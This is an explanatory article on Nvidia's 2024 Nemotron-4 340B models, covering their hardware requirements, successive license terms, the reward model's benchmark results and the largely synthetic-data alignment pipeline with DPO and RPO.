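# Nemotron-4 340B: Nvidia's 2024 open model for generating synthetic training data

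## What Nvidia released and what the license allows

Nemotron-4 340B is a family of three large language models that Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, released on 14 June 2024. Nvidia built the family mainly to write training examples that other developers could use to train smaller models, and released it under a new license that allowed this use commercially and free of charge. Newer models have long since surpassed its benchmark scores. The release still matters for its license, for a reward model that led its main benchmark in 2024, for an alignment process that ran almost entirely on machine-written data, and for a training run large enough to be relevant to rules that classify models by the computing power used to train them.

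Nvidia has used the name Nemotron 4 for two different generations of models. The second, announced on 1 December 2026, is a family with a new architecture whose first member, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027. The name repeats because Nvidia restarted its numbering after the 340B. *LLM Info*, Nvidia's overview from August 2026, lists a Nemotron-3 8B from 2023 and the 340B from 2024, followed by models built on Meta's Llama (now "Nemotron 1"), Nemotron 2 in August 2025 and Nemotron 3 from December 2025.

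### Three models and one pipeline

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text as the training software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) lists 331.6 billion parameters in the network itself and 9.4 billion in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, 341 billion in all. Nvidia pretrained the model on 9 trillion tokens: 70% English text, 15% text in 53 natural languages and 15% computer code. For the last trillion, Nvidia gave more weight to the better sources and added a few question-and-answer examples.

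The Base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Nvidia made the other two releases by fine-tuning Base, which means training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The Instruct model follows instructions and holds a conversation, chiefly in English. The Reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns only scores, which rate the response's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

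In its release announcement, Nvidia presented the models as a pipeline for synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model rather than collected from people. For example, a bank might want a small model to answer customers' questions but have only a few hundred real conversations to train it on. The bank can use Instruct to write thousands of questions and several answers to each, score every answer with Reward, discard the low-scoring answers and train the small model on the rest. A high score does not guarantee that an answer is true, and Nvidia told users to check that the data were accurate and safe for their purpose.

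### The hardware it needed

Nvidia chose the size of the model to suit a machine it sells, the DGX H100, which holds eight H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each. The sum is simple:

- 341 billion parameters at one byte each (the 8-bit format FP8) take 341 GB.
- The same parameters at two bytes each (the 16-bit format BF16) take 682 GB.
- Eight chips at 80 GB each hold 640 GB.

The model fits on one machine in FP8 with 299 GB to spare, but in BF16 it needs 42 GB more than the machine has. While generating text, the model also stores a running record of the text so far. Based on the dimensions in the technical report, this record takes 294,912 numbers per token (96 layers × 2 vectors × 8 heads × 192 numbers). At two bytes per number, the record for a text of the maximum length takes about 2.4 GB. In FP8, the spare memory could in principle hold about 120 such records at once, before other overheads,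 which is an advantage for anyone who wants to generate millions of examples.

The one-machine claim depends on FP8, though. Nvidia's model card, *Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct*, lists hardware only for BF16: eight H200 chips, which have more memory, or sixteen H100s or A100s in two machines. The card's sample script also starts a two-machine job and runs through Nvidia's NeMo software. A developer who followed the card with H100s needed twice the hardware described in the technical report.

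Base needs much more memory than Alibaba's Qwen-2 72B, a model about a fifth its size, but it was not better across the board in Nvidia's own table of 2024 results. Base scored higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks (85.4 against 82.4). It scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (81.1 against 84.2), and lower by a wider margin on the programming test HumanEval (57.3 against 64.6). These scores are for the untuned models, so they don't show which one wrote better training data after tuning.

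A second limit was the context length of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, which the prompt and response must share. That is plenty for a question and its answer but far too little for a long contract or a codebase. Nvidia's main Nemotron 3 text models of 2025 and 2026 accept up to a million tokens.

### What "open" covered

Nvidia called the models "open access". It published the weights (the trained parameters) of all three models, the code for training and running them, the prompts it used to generate synthetic data, and HelpSteer2, its dataset of responses rated by people.

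Nvidia did not publish the pretraining corpus. The technical report gives the proportions above and lists broad kinds of source, including web documents, news articles, scientific papers and books. For details it refers readers to Nvidia's earlier report on a smaller model, Nemotron-4 15B, which used the same blend. The 340B models are therefore accurately described as "open-weight". An outsider could run them, alter them and study their internals, but could not rebuild Base from scratch or check whether a particular book or test question had been in its training text.

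Nvidia has since shared more of its data, but with restrictions. It says the data it has published for Nemotron includes more than 10 trillion pretraining tokens. But it also states in *LLM Info* that the agreement covering its pretraining corpora allows only internal training, forbids redistribution and lets either party end it on 30 days' notice.

### The change of license

Someone using a model to make training data needs a license that allows training on the output. Nvidia's previous license, the AI Foundation Models Community License of November 2023, barred users from using a model or its outputs to "develop or improve any other large language model". The only exception was for Nvidia's own models and their derivatives. Derivatives included any model trained on synthetic data from an Nvidia model to perform similarly. A model trained on the outputs was therefore either forbidden or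 subject to Nvidia's terms, which required a paid subscription for production use and let Nvidia end the license if it judged the models no longer commercially viable.

Nvidia wrote a new license for the 340B, the Open Model License Agreement. It is free of charge and permits commercial use and redistribution. Nvidia claims no ownership of the model's outputs, and the license's definition of a derivative includes the sentence "An output is not a Derivative Model." Anyone who redistributes the model must include the license and a short notice. Users own the modified versions they make and may attach different terms to them.

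Under the license, "Works based on the Model" still count as derivatives, and Nvidia never specified whether these include models trained on Nemotron's outputs. This ambiguity matters little, because Nvidia had deleted the 2023 wording about synthetic data and advertised the model for generating training data. Even if a court called the new model a derivative, its maker would own it and could sell it.

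The limits lie elsewhere, and some of them are sharper than the word "permissive" suggests:

- A user who sues anyone, not only Nvidia, claiming that the model infringes a copyright or patent loses the license on the day of filing. A publisher that uses Instruct and later suspects that its books were in the corpus would have to choose between the model and the lawsuit.
- Nvidia may update the license to comply with laws and regulations, and users must then accept the new text or stop using the model. The license is "perpetual" only subject to that.
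- Nvidia prohibits any unlawful use, and gives illegal surveillance, illegal collection of biometric data and illegal harassment as examples.
- Users must indemnify Nvidia, that is, cover its costs, if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model or its outputs. If Instruct reproduces a protected passage and the passage ends up in someone's training set, the bill goes to the user.

The indemnity is probably the most serious of the four for anyone making synthetic data, because Nvidia, unlike the user, knows what went into the corpus.

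The license was still generous compared with those of rival models. Meta's April 2024 license for Llama 3 barred users from using its outputs to improve any other language model, in wording close to that of Nvidia's own 2023 license. It also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. The Nemotron-4 340B license had neither condition. Meta lifted its ban on training with outputs in July 2024, with Llama 3.1.

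### Revisions from 2025 to 2026

Nvidia tightened the license on 28 April 2025, making it end automatically if a user bypassed or weakened a safety guardrail in the model. The new version also replaced the short ethics clause with a reference to separate "Trustworthy AI" terms, and required a credit line from anyone who trained a model on outputs of Cosmos, Nvidia's multimodal family. Six months later, Nvidia softened the guardrail rule so that users kept the license if they put a substantially similar guardrail in place.

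Nvidia made larger changes with Nemotron 3. In the newly written Nemotron Open Model License of 15 December 2025, it made the grant irrevocable and dropped the guardrail rule, the ethics clause and its right to update the terms. It kept the indemnity and widened the litigation clause, which now applies to users who claim that either the model or an output infringes. Nvidia's Open Model Agreement of April 2026, which covers the multimodal Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, has nearly the same wording.

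Nvidia later stopped using its own license for new Nemotron models. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a short license for AI models, and announced that Nvidia would adopt it for future Nemotron releases. Nemotron 3 Ultra was the first Nemotron model released under it, and Nvidia used it again for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August 2026.

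| License | Training other models on outputs | Special grounds for losing the license | Does the user indemnify Nvidia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | No, except Nvidia's models and derivatives | Legal proceedings against Nvidia over the models; Nvidia's commercial or liability concerns | Yes |
| June 2024 (Nemotron-4 340B) | Yes | Infringement suit over the model; refusal of updated terms | Yes |
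| April 2025 | Yes, with a credit line for Cosmos | As in June 2024, plus bypassing a guardrail | Yes |
| October 2025 | Yes, with a credit line for Cosmos | As in April 2025, unless the user adds a similar guardrail | Yes |
| December 2025 and April 2026 | Yes | Infringement suit over the model or its outputs | Yes |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Yes, in express terms | Infringement suit over the model, unless in reply to one | No |

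None of this clearly changed the terms for the 340B. A May 2025 version of its model card still links to the June 2024 license text, which Nvidia may update only for legal and regulatory compliance.

### Permissive, but not open source

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition gives "open source" a fairly strict meaning in software. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the Linux Foundation's request that the Initiative approve the OpenMDW-1.1 license, cites four of the definition's criteria. A license must permit modified versions, and it must not discriminate against persons or groups, discriminate against fields of endeavor, or restrict other software distributed with the licensed material.

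The June 2024 license has good terms for modified versions, but its conditions on use are a problem. Because it bans unlawful use, using the model in a way that breaks any applicable law also breaches the license. The MIT License, a standard open-source license, requires only that copies keep the license text and its notices. Unlike the MIT License, Nvidia's license also lets the company change the terms later, so users cannot know what it will require in three years.

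The maintainers of ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of license texts, make much the same distinction. They list Nvidia's 2025 Open Model License as "Proprietary Free" and the December 2025 Nemotron license as "Permissive". The Open Model License is stricter than the license on the 340B, so its label is only suggestive for that model. Nvidia has been inconsistent. Its product page calls the Nemotron models "truly open source", but in *LLM Info* it concedes that the Open Source Initiative has approved neither OpenMDW-1.1 nor the December 2025 license, and that "open weights" is the right description.

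Even OpenMDW-1.1 met resistance in review. Replying to Dolan's request in *For Approval*, the lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026) wrote that she would not call it an acceptable open source license, because the licensor might be able to end it "at the licensor's whim" and a user could lose a whole business as a result. Her objection would apply more strongly to the 340B's license, because users can lose their rights under it in more ways. Calling Nvidia's terms "permissive" was fair in comparison with other AI licenses of mid-2024, but an exaggeration by the standards of open-source software.

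### Use by others

Nvidia wrote in August 2026 that the 340B was superseded but "still cited as a synthetic-data generator". It did not say who cites it, and there is little public evidence of outside projects that built their training sets with Instruct. The hardware requirements may partly explain this, since a team that needed two eight-chip machines to follow the model card had good reason to try a 70-billion-parameter model first.

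The license can make it hard to trace the model's use for generating synthetic data. A developer who redistributes the model must include Nvidia's notice, but one who only trains on its outputs doesn't have to credit Nvidia or disclose that it did so. This freedom also made the release attractive for synthetic data.

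## The reward model and its benchmark ranking

In Nvidia's pipeline, the Reward model sorts good examples from bad ones. Like any reward model, it gives each response one or more scores that estimate how highly people would rate it. Developers use these scores to filter data, pick the best of several answers, and train language models to produce higher-scoring responses through reinforcement learning. Errors in the scores carry over into the models trained with them. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, the filtered data will contain too many of them.

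### Pairwise and regression models

Most reward models learn from pairs. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

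P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the probabilities, and a 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a 2 on another.

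Nvidia instead used regression, training its model to predict the ratings themselves. It removed the layer that Base uses to pick the next token and put a new linear layer in its place. This layer converts the 18,432 numbers that the network computes at the end of a response into five, one for each attribute that the model rates. Human raters had scored each attribute from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2*, Nvidia's paper on the training data (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), reports that training minimized the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and human ratings. Training ran for two epochs, or passes through the data.

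A weighted sum combines the five numbers into one score. The weights for the 340B were 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. (The paper prints the first as "0, 3", evidently a misprint, since the list would otherwise have one entry too many.)

Nvidia's main argument for this design is that it helps the model distinguish quality from length. Longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a model trained only on which response was preferred may start to treat length itself as quality. Predicting verbosity as a separate number makes this less likely, and the negative weight on verbosity then lowers the score of padded responses.

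An example from Nvidia's instructions to its raters shows how the sum works. The prompt contains a paragraph about a pop song and asks, yes or no, whether the paragraph includes any religious comments. Nvidia assigned the ratings, and the last column applies the 340B's weights to them.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
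| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |
| "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5.51 |

The short answer, "No", scores 0.49 higher. The longer one loses 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.66 for verbosity, but gains 0.47 for more complex language. From this example, a pairwise model would learn only that "No" was preferred. It would need other examples to learn whether length was the reason.

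### HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. More than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. Nvidia kept only the users' side of the conversations. It removed prompts that contained code or were not in English because it did not expect its raters to be able to judge them. The raters were about 1,000 people in the United States hired through the company Scale AI. Nvidia's own models wrote about 86% of the responses. The rest came from the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B and from human writers.

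At least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and Nvidia kept the three ratings that agreed best. If those three still differed by more than 2 points, it dropped the prompt. Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations, which makes the dataset expensive for its size.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement on helpfulness started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the instructions, removed unreliable raters and selected the ratings closest to one another, and to 0.791 after the final filtering. Part of this rise is automatic, because discarding ratings that disagree raises agreement among the rest. Ratings of verbosity, the attribute that matters most for Nvidia's argument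 about length, were among the noisier ones, with agreement reaching only 0.548.

### First place in June 2024

RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, was the standard test of reward models at the time. It has 2,985 comparisons, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a model gets a comparison right if it scores the better response higher. Guessing gives 50%. There are four main categories:

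- Chat (358 comparisons) has fairly obvious differences in quality.
- Chat-Hard (456) has trick questions and responses that differ subtly.
- Safety (740) tests whether the model prefers refusals of dangerous requests and answers to harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct mathematics and code against flawed versions.

Nvidia's overall score is the plain average of the four categories. The 340B scored 92.0, the highest on the leaderboard on 12 June 2024. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* compares it only with proprietary models, of which Cohere's May 2024 model came closest at 89.5. But in the HelpSteer2 paper, the next-highest score was 90.8, from ArmoRM, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

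| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average of four | Prior Sets | Average of five | Prior Sets at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.0 | 67.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| Cohere, May 2024 | 96.4 | 71.3 | 92.7 | 97.7 | 89.5 | 78.2 | 87.3 | 88.3 |

Both rivals beat the 340B in three of the four categories. The 340B came first overall because of Chat-Hard, where it led Cohere's model by 15.8 points, or about 72 comparisons. Nvidia considers this the most relevant category, since developers usually start with a good model and want to tell its good responses from its excellent ones. That is reasonable for a model meant to filter the output of other strong models.

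Wang and colleagues found the five weights by a search. They report that similar weights for a smaller model were the ones that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench's own prompts. If they chose the 340B's weights the same way, its score benefited from some tuning on the test. Five weights are too few to memorize 2,985 comparisons, but the 340B led ArmoRM by only 1.2 points.

### The category that Nvidia left out

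RewardBench also had a fifth category, Prior Sets, made up of test questions from older preference datasets. The 340B did badly on it, scoring 67.4. The last two columns of the table above add this category to the average. At equal weight, the 340B drops to third, behind ArmoRM and Cohere's model. At half weight, which Lambert and colleagues used for their final score, it stays first by 0.3 points.

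Nvidia published the 67.4 score but left it out of the average for three reasons. The category favors models trained on the older datasets it draws on. Several of these datasets seem to contain many labeling errors, since models don't exceed 70% on them even after training on the datasets' own training data. Some competitors also had no score for the category, which would make the averages hard to compare.

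These are good reasons to give Prior Sets less weight. Lambert and colleagues also cited noise and poorly defined tasks, but they halved its weight rather than excluding it. Under the RewardBench paper's scoring, the 340B scored 89.3, and its lead was small enough that slightly different weights could have reversed it.

### Data, size and method

Nvidia credited the result to its base model, data and method. The evidence is strongest for the data. Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 70B separately on four datasets and got benchmark scores of 88.8 with HelpSteer2, 79.1 with Open Assistant, 73.9 with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 66.1 with the first HelpSteer. HH-RLHF has more than 160,000 comparisons, so careful rating mattered more than quantity.

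Replacing Llama 3 70B with the 340B model added another 3.2 points, but some of that gain may come from differences in pretraining rather than size. Later evidence suggests that size mattered rather little. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia applied the same five-attribute method to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and got 92.4, slightly more than with the 340B model, which is almost five times as large.

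The same paper compared regression and pairwise training on the same prompts and responses, using Nvidia's additional ratings of which of the two responses raters preferred and how strongly. The best regression model scored 93.0 and the best pairwise model trained from scratch scored 92.7, which is practically a tie. The pairwise model's training used the strength of each preference, and without that information the score fell to 91.5.

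Predicting five attributes did not improve the overall score either. A model that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0, against 92.4 for the one that predicted all five, although the five-attribute model did better on Chat-Hard (85.5 against 84.2). One likely explanation is that HelpSteer2 had little length bias to correct. Its helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity, so even a pairwise model would not learn from them to prefer longer responses.

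Regression has a practical advantage for synthetic data. A predicted helpfulness of 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can discard every response below a fixed threshold. With a pairwise model, the developer can only rank responses to the same prompt, and might keep a bad one because the others were worse.

### How Nvidia lost the lead

The 340B held first place for less than four months. By 1 October 2024, several models from other developers had passed it, led by a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Skywork AI, which scored 93.8. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes training it on about 82,000 public preference pairs, including 7,221 from Nvidia's own open dataset, HelpSteer2. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model also beat the 340B, with 92.5.

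Nvidia regained the lead that day with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which scored 94.1. Nvidia first trained a regression model on helpfulness alone, then trained it further on pairs of responses, giving more weight to strong preferences. Finally, it moved the parameters somewhat further in the direction the second step had moved them. The model gives each response a single score with no fixed scale, and its scores for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Nvidia's most accurate reward model therefore no longer had the five attributes or a fixed threshold, and Nvidia recommended regression mainly for filtering data.

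The new model still trailed Skywork's on Chat-Hard, by 85.7 to 91.4. Wang and colleagues found that the two models were within 2.2 points where people had decided which response was better, but that Skywork's led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had decided, perhaps because Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgments. So Chat-Hard, the category that put the 340B in first place, partly measures agreement with GPT-4. This probably didn't favor the 340B, whose training ratings all came from people.

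### Harder tests

In RewardBench, the better and worse responses often come from different writers, so a reward model can sometimes pick the right one by its style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by having GPT-4o write both responses, one of them with an error, and by including a short, a long and a formatted version of each. The 340B reward model scored 69.5% and ranked third of nearly 40 models, just behind two 8-billion-parameter models with 70.1% and 70.0%.

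The results partly support Nvidia's claim about length. When the wrong answer was longer or better formatted, the 340B was right 56.1% of the time, which is still poor but better than the top model's 46.6%, a score worse than guessing. The 340B scored about 60% in both mathematics and code, compared with 93.7% in RewardBench's Reasoning category.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the 340B's correctness scores against its verbosity scores. The correctness scores separated right answers from wrong ones at any length, as intended, only for safety prompts. In mathematics and code, the two groups overlapped heavily. So the model could identify long answers but often failed to identify wrong ones. The problem may lie more in how the attributes were implemented than in the idea of scoring them separately. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) finds that reward models in general often struggle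 to capture several dimensions of preference, and suggests that training them on several objectives could help.

Nvidia told developers that the successor's score of 94.1 meant the model could identify the response people prefer 94% of the time, but it did so much less often in a later test. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that includes a large set of real human preferences, and the 70B model scored 64.2% on that part. GPT-4o reached only 67.7%, so people's choices are hard for any model to predict.

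*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the 64.2% figure in a comparison of reward models on seven benchmarks. By then, the best small models scored far higher than the 340B. Skywork's new 8-billion-parameter model, trained with a purely pairwise method on 26 million preference pairs, scored 96.4 on the original RewardBench.

It also scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, leading the published table of top models in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). In this harder successor to RewardBench, a model must pick the one good response among four, and scores are about 20 points lower. The 340B's absence from the table doesn't alone mean it did badly, because Nvidia's 70B model is missing too, although its score of 76.7 in the Skywork comparison was high enough to be included.

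### What a high score predicts

Developers care more about the quality of the models a reward model helps train than about its ranking, and RewardBench predicted that quality poorly. In the RM-Bench study, RewardBench scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the quality of the trained models, compared with 0.55 for RM-Bench scores. The comparison used only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

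In the broader Skywork comparison, results on other tests did not consistently improve as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90. In the paper's own table, a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 8.7 points below Nvidia's 70B model on RewardBench but beat it on five of the six other benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 models on the leaderboard shared a base model or very similar training data.

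Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's usefulness better for choosing among responses than for reinforcement learning. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses, their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The researchers then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very low scores were a warning sign of poor results, but models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) suggests that accuracy is a poor predictor here because it counts every error as harmful, while different errors affect training in different ways.

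Reinforcement learning also went much worse when the reward model and the model in training came from different lineages, even if the reward model had a top score. Nvidia avoided this problem when it trained Instruct, because both Instruct and Reward descend from Base. An outside developer who wanted to train a Llama model with Reward would have had more reason to worry. Picking the best of several responses was less affected by a difference in lineage, and it is much closer to the filtering that Nvidia advertised Reward for.

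## How the Instruct model was trained on synthetic data

Nvidia turned Base into Instruct in two steps, with help from Reward. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate good responses. In preference fine-tuning, it learned to favor better responses over worse ones. Both steps used hundreds of thousands of examples. Nvidia had language models write nearly all of them because having people write them is slow and expensive.

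### From a topic to a training example

The pipeline began with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral AI. Nvidia prompted it to generate broad topics and then subtopics, and added some topics by hand, for a total of about 3,000. For machine learning, an example topic in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, Mixtral might generate the question "What is machine learning?" These first questions were usually very short, so Nvidia had Mixtral revise them. The revised question might be about how a hospital could use machine learning to read X-rays and what mistakes to expect. Nvidia also added formatting instructions to some prompts, such as to answer in three paragraphs.

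For other prompts, Mixtral generated questions about web documents, as well as math and coding problems based on lists of 17,000 mathematical keywords and 12,000 Python keywords.

Next, a model answers the hospital question, then plays the user, asks a follow-up and answers it, continuing until the dialogue has three turns. Nvidia gave the simulated user a personality (one version was told to be critical and concise) and deleted polite filler such as "Thank you for...". The Reward model then scored each dialogue, and Nvidia discarded those below a fixed threshold and used the rest as SFT examples.

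Preference fine-tuning needs triplets of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Nvidia kept the prompts for the two fine-tuning steps separate, so a triplet would start from a different question, such as one about vaccines. Several intermediate versions of the model answer it, and a judge decides which answer is better. To get harder comparisons, Nvidia took all the answers from its best model at the time.

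Nvidia also mixed in real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Mixtral's answers to these scored lower on helpfulness than its answers to the synthetic prompts, so Nvidia concluded that the real prompts were harder. In a follow-up study, Nvidia researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of prompt (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*). The real prompts gave better results, but the test favored them because its prompts were also real.

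### Three kinds of judge

When a prompt had a known answer, as in the math datasets GSM8K and MATH, Nvidia chose a correct response and rejected an incorrect one. For formatting instructions, a program checked the responses, for instance by counting paragraphs. But most prompts have no answer that a program can check.

For those, Nvidia first used a language model to judge which of two responses was better. It asked the model twice, reversing the order the second time, because such judges tend to favor one position. Nvidia kept the pair only if the two verdicts agreed.

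Nvidia later switched from a language model judge to Reward because Reward was more accurate on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category. Reward scored 0.87 and the language model scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The technical report doesn't name the language model, which was evidently not a strong judge. In Nvidia's own RewardBench table, two versions of GPT-4 scored about 0.75 on Chat-Hard and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.81. Reward still beat all of them, so the switch made sense, but its lead over them was much smaller than its lead over the unnamed model.

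### Checking the 98% figure

Nvidia states that its pipeline generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference fine-tuning. The sizes of the training sets support this:

| Training set | Examples |
|---|---|
| Code SFT | 800,000 |
| General SFT | 200,000 |
| DPO (first preference stage) | 160,000 |
| RPO (second preference stage) | 300,000 |
| Total | 1,460,000 |
| Human-annotated examples | about 20,000 |

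Of the 1,460,000 examples used to train the Instruct model, 20,000 (1.4%) were human-annotated and the other 98.6% were synthetic. Even if every example used for direct preference optimization (DPO) was reused in the reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) set, and so was counted twice, the synthetic share would still be 98.5%. Without the code set, the human share would be 3%.

The percentage leaves out a good deal of human work, though. People wrote the LMSYS prompts and the GSM8K and MATH problems. Nvidia also added existing datasets on science, financial reports and tables, some with human annotations, and it is unclear how the company counted them. The percentage also excludes pretraining, which gave the Base model most of its knowledge.

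The human ratings in HelpSteer2 had an influence far out of proportion to their number, because the Reward model was trained on them. Its scores determined which dialogues were kept and, in the later rounds, which responses were treated as better.

### Can a student beat its teacher?

Nvidia worked on alignment while it was still pretraining Base. In the first round, it used data generated by Mixtral to align an unfinished checkpoint of Base. The resulting model beat Mixtral and replaced it as the data generator for the second round, in which Nvidia aligned a later checkpoint. Nvidia called this "iterative weak-to-strong alignment", where "weak" and "strong" refer to benchmark results, not size.

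The name comes from weak-to-strong generalization, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied in 2023 to learn how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that problem, they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and measured how much of their ability the strong models showed despite the errors in the labels. Nvidia was trying to produce the best model it could, so it improved the student, the teacher and the data between rounds and filtered out bad examples. Its success is therefore only weak evidence on Burns's question.

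Nvidia concluded that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model." This is true in the narrow sense that the first student beat its teacher, Mixtral. But the student's base checkpoint was already stronger than Mixtral's base model before alignment, and it had received more pretraining by the second round.

Filtering can also make a dataset better than the teacher model's usual output. If a teacher solves a math problem one time in four and a program keeps only the correct solutions, the student trains only on those. The 340-billion-parameter Reward model, trained on human ratings, could do something similar for open-ended questions, though less reliably. Nvidia published no test that isolated the teacher's effect by training the same checkpoint separately on data from different teachers. It did report that better data produced better models from the same base, so the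 choice of teacher still mattered.

A year later Nvidia took nearly the opposite position. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia's report on a family of reasoning models, states that distillation (training a student on a teacher's outputs) "inherently sets an upper bound on the student's performance". With SFT, the largest model could approach but not exceed its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. It surpassed DeepSeek-R1 on a test of graduate-level science only after reinforcement learning. The two positions are compatible if the limit applies only to pure imitation, since the 2024 students also learned from checked answers and ranked responses.

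For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia trained a single student model with more than ten specialized teachers. The student beat the relevant teacher on two of 11 benchmarks and trailed it on the other nine. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the student closed only 17% of the gap with its teacher.

### Supervised fine-tuning in two stages

Nvidia split supervised fine-tuning (SFT) into two stages, with code alone in the first. Developers usually mix all their SFT data together, but Nvidia found that some behaviors then conflicted, especially in coding, and that changing the proportions didn't help. A method called Genetic Instruct produced the 800,000 code examples by repeatedly altering and recombining a small number of good ones, while a language model rejected those that looked wrong. The second stage used 200,000 general examples, including some of the code so that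 the model would retain its coding ability.

### DPO and RPO

Nvidia began preference fine-tuning with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy called the reference. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to response y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference gives to it. The model's implicit reward gap is

a = β [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

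where β is a constant that the developer sets. The gap is positive if training has raised the chosen response's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's. With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the function in the Bradley-Terry formula, the DPO loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(a)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favor a chosen response over a rejected one. Its loss always falls as the gap between their relative probabilities grows, so DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart, even if the rejected one was nearly as good. Nvidia saw the probabilities of both responses drop during training, even when the chosen response was good. Gains on one benchmark often came with losses on another. Nvidia reduced the problem by adding a small supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term that rewarded the model for reproducing the chosen response.

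It then developed Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which also uses the size of the difference. Let b be the gap between Reward's scores for the two responses, multiplied by a constant that Nvidia set to 1. The loss measures how far the model's gap is from Reward's:

L_RPO = σ(b) log[σ(b) / σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) log[(1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a))]

The loss is zero when a = b. Suppose Reward scores the chosen response only 0.2 higher, but the model's implicit gap has already reached 2. The gradient, or slope of the loss with respect to a, shows what each method does next (leaving out the SFT term):

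- DPO: σ(2) − 1 = 0.88 − 1 ≈ −0.12. The slope is negative, so training widens the gap further.
- RPO: σ(2) − σ(0.2) = 0.88 − 0.55 ≈ +0.33. The slope is positive, so training narrows the gap.

If Reward's gap were 4 instead, the RPO gradient would be about −0.10, and RPO and DPO would behave almost identically. Sun and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of RPO in which the reward gap is infinite.

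### What each stage added

Nvidia ran three rounds of RPO, each starting from the result of the last and using it as the new reference. The technical report gives these scores from 2024:

| Benchmark | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 (Instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
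| GSM8K (school math) | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
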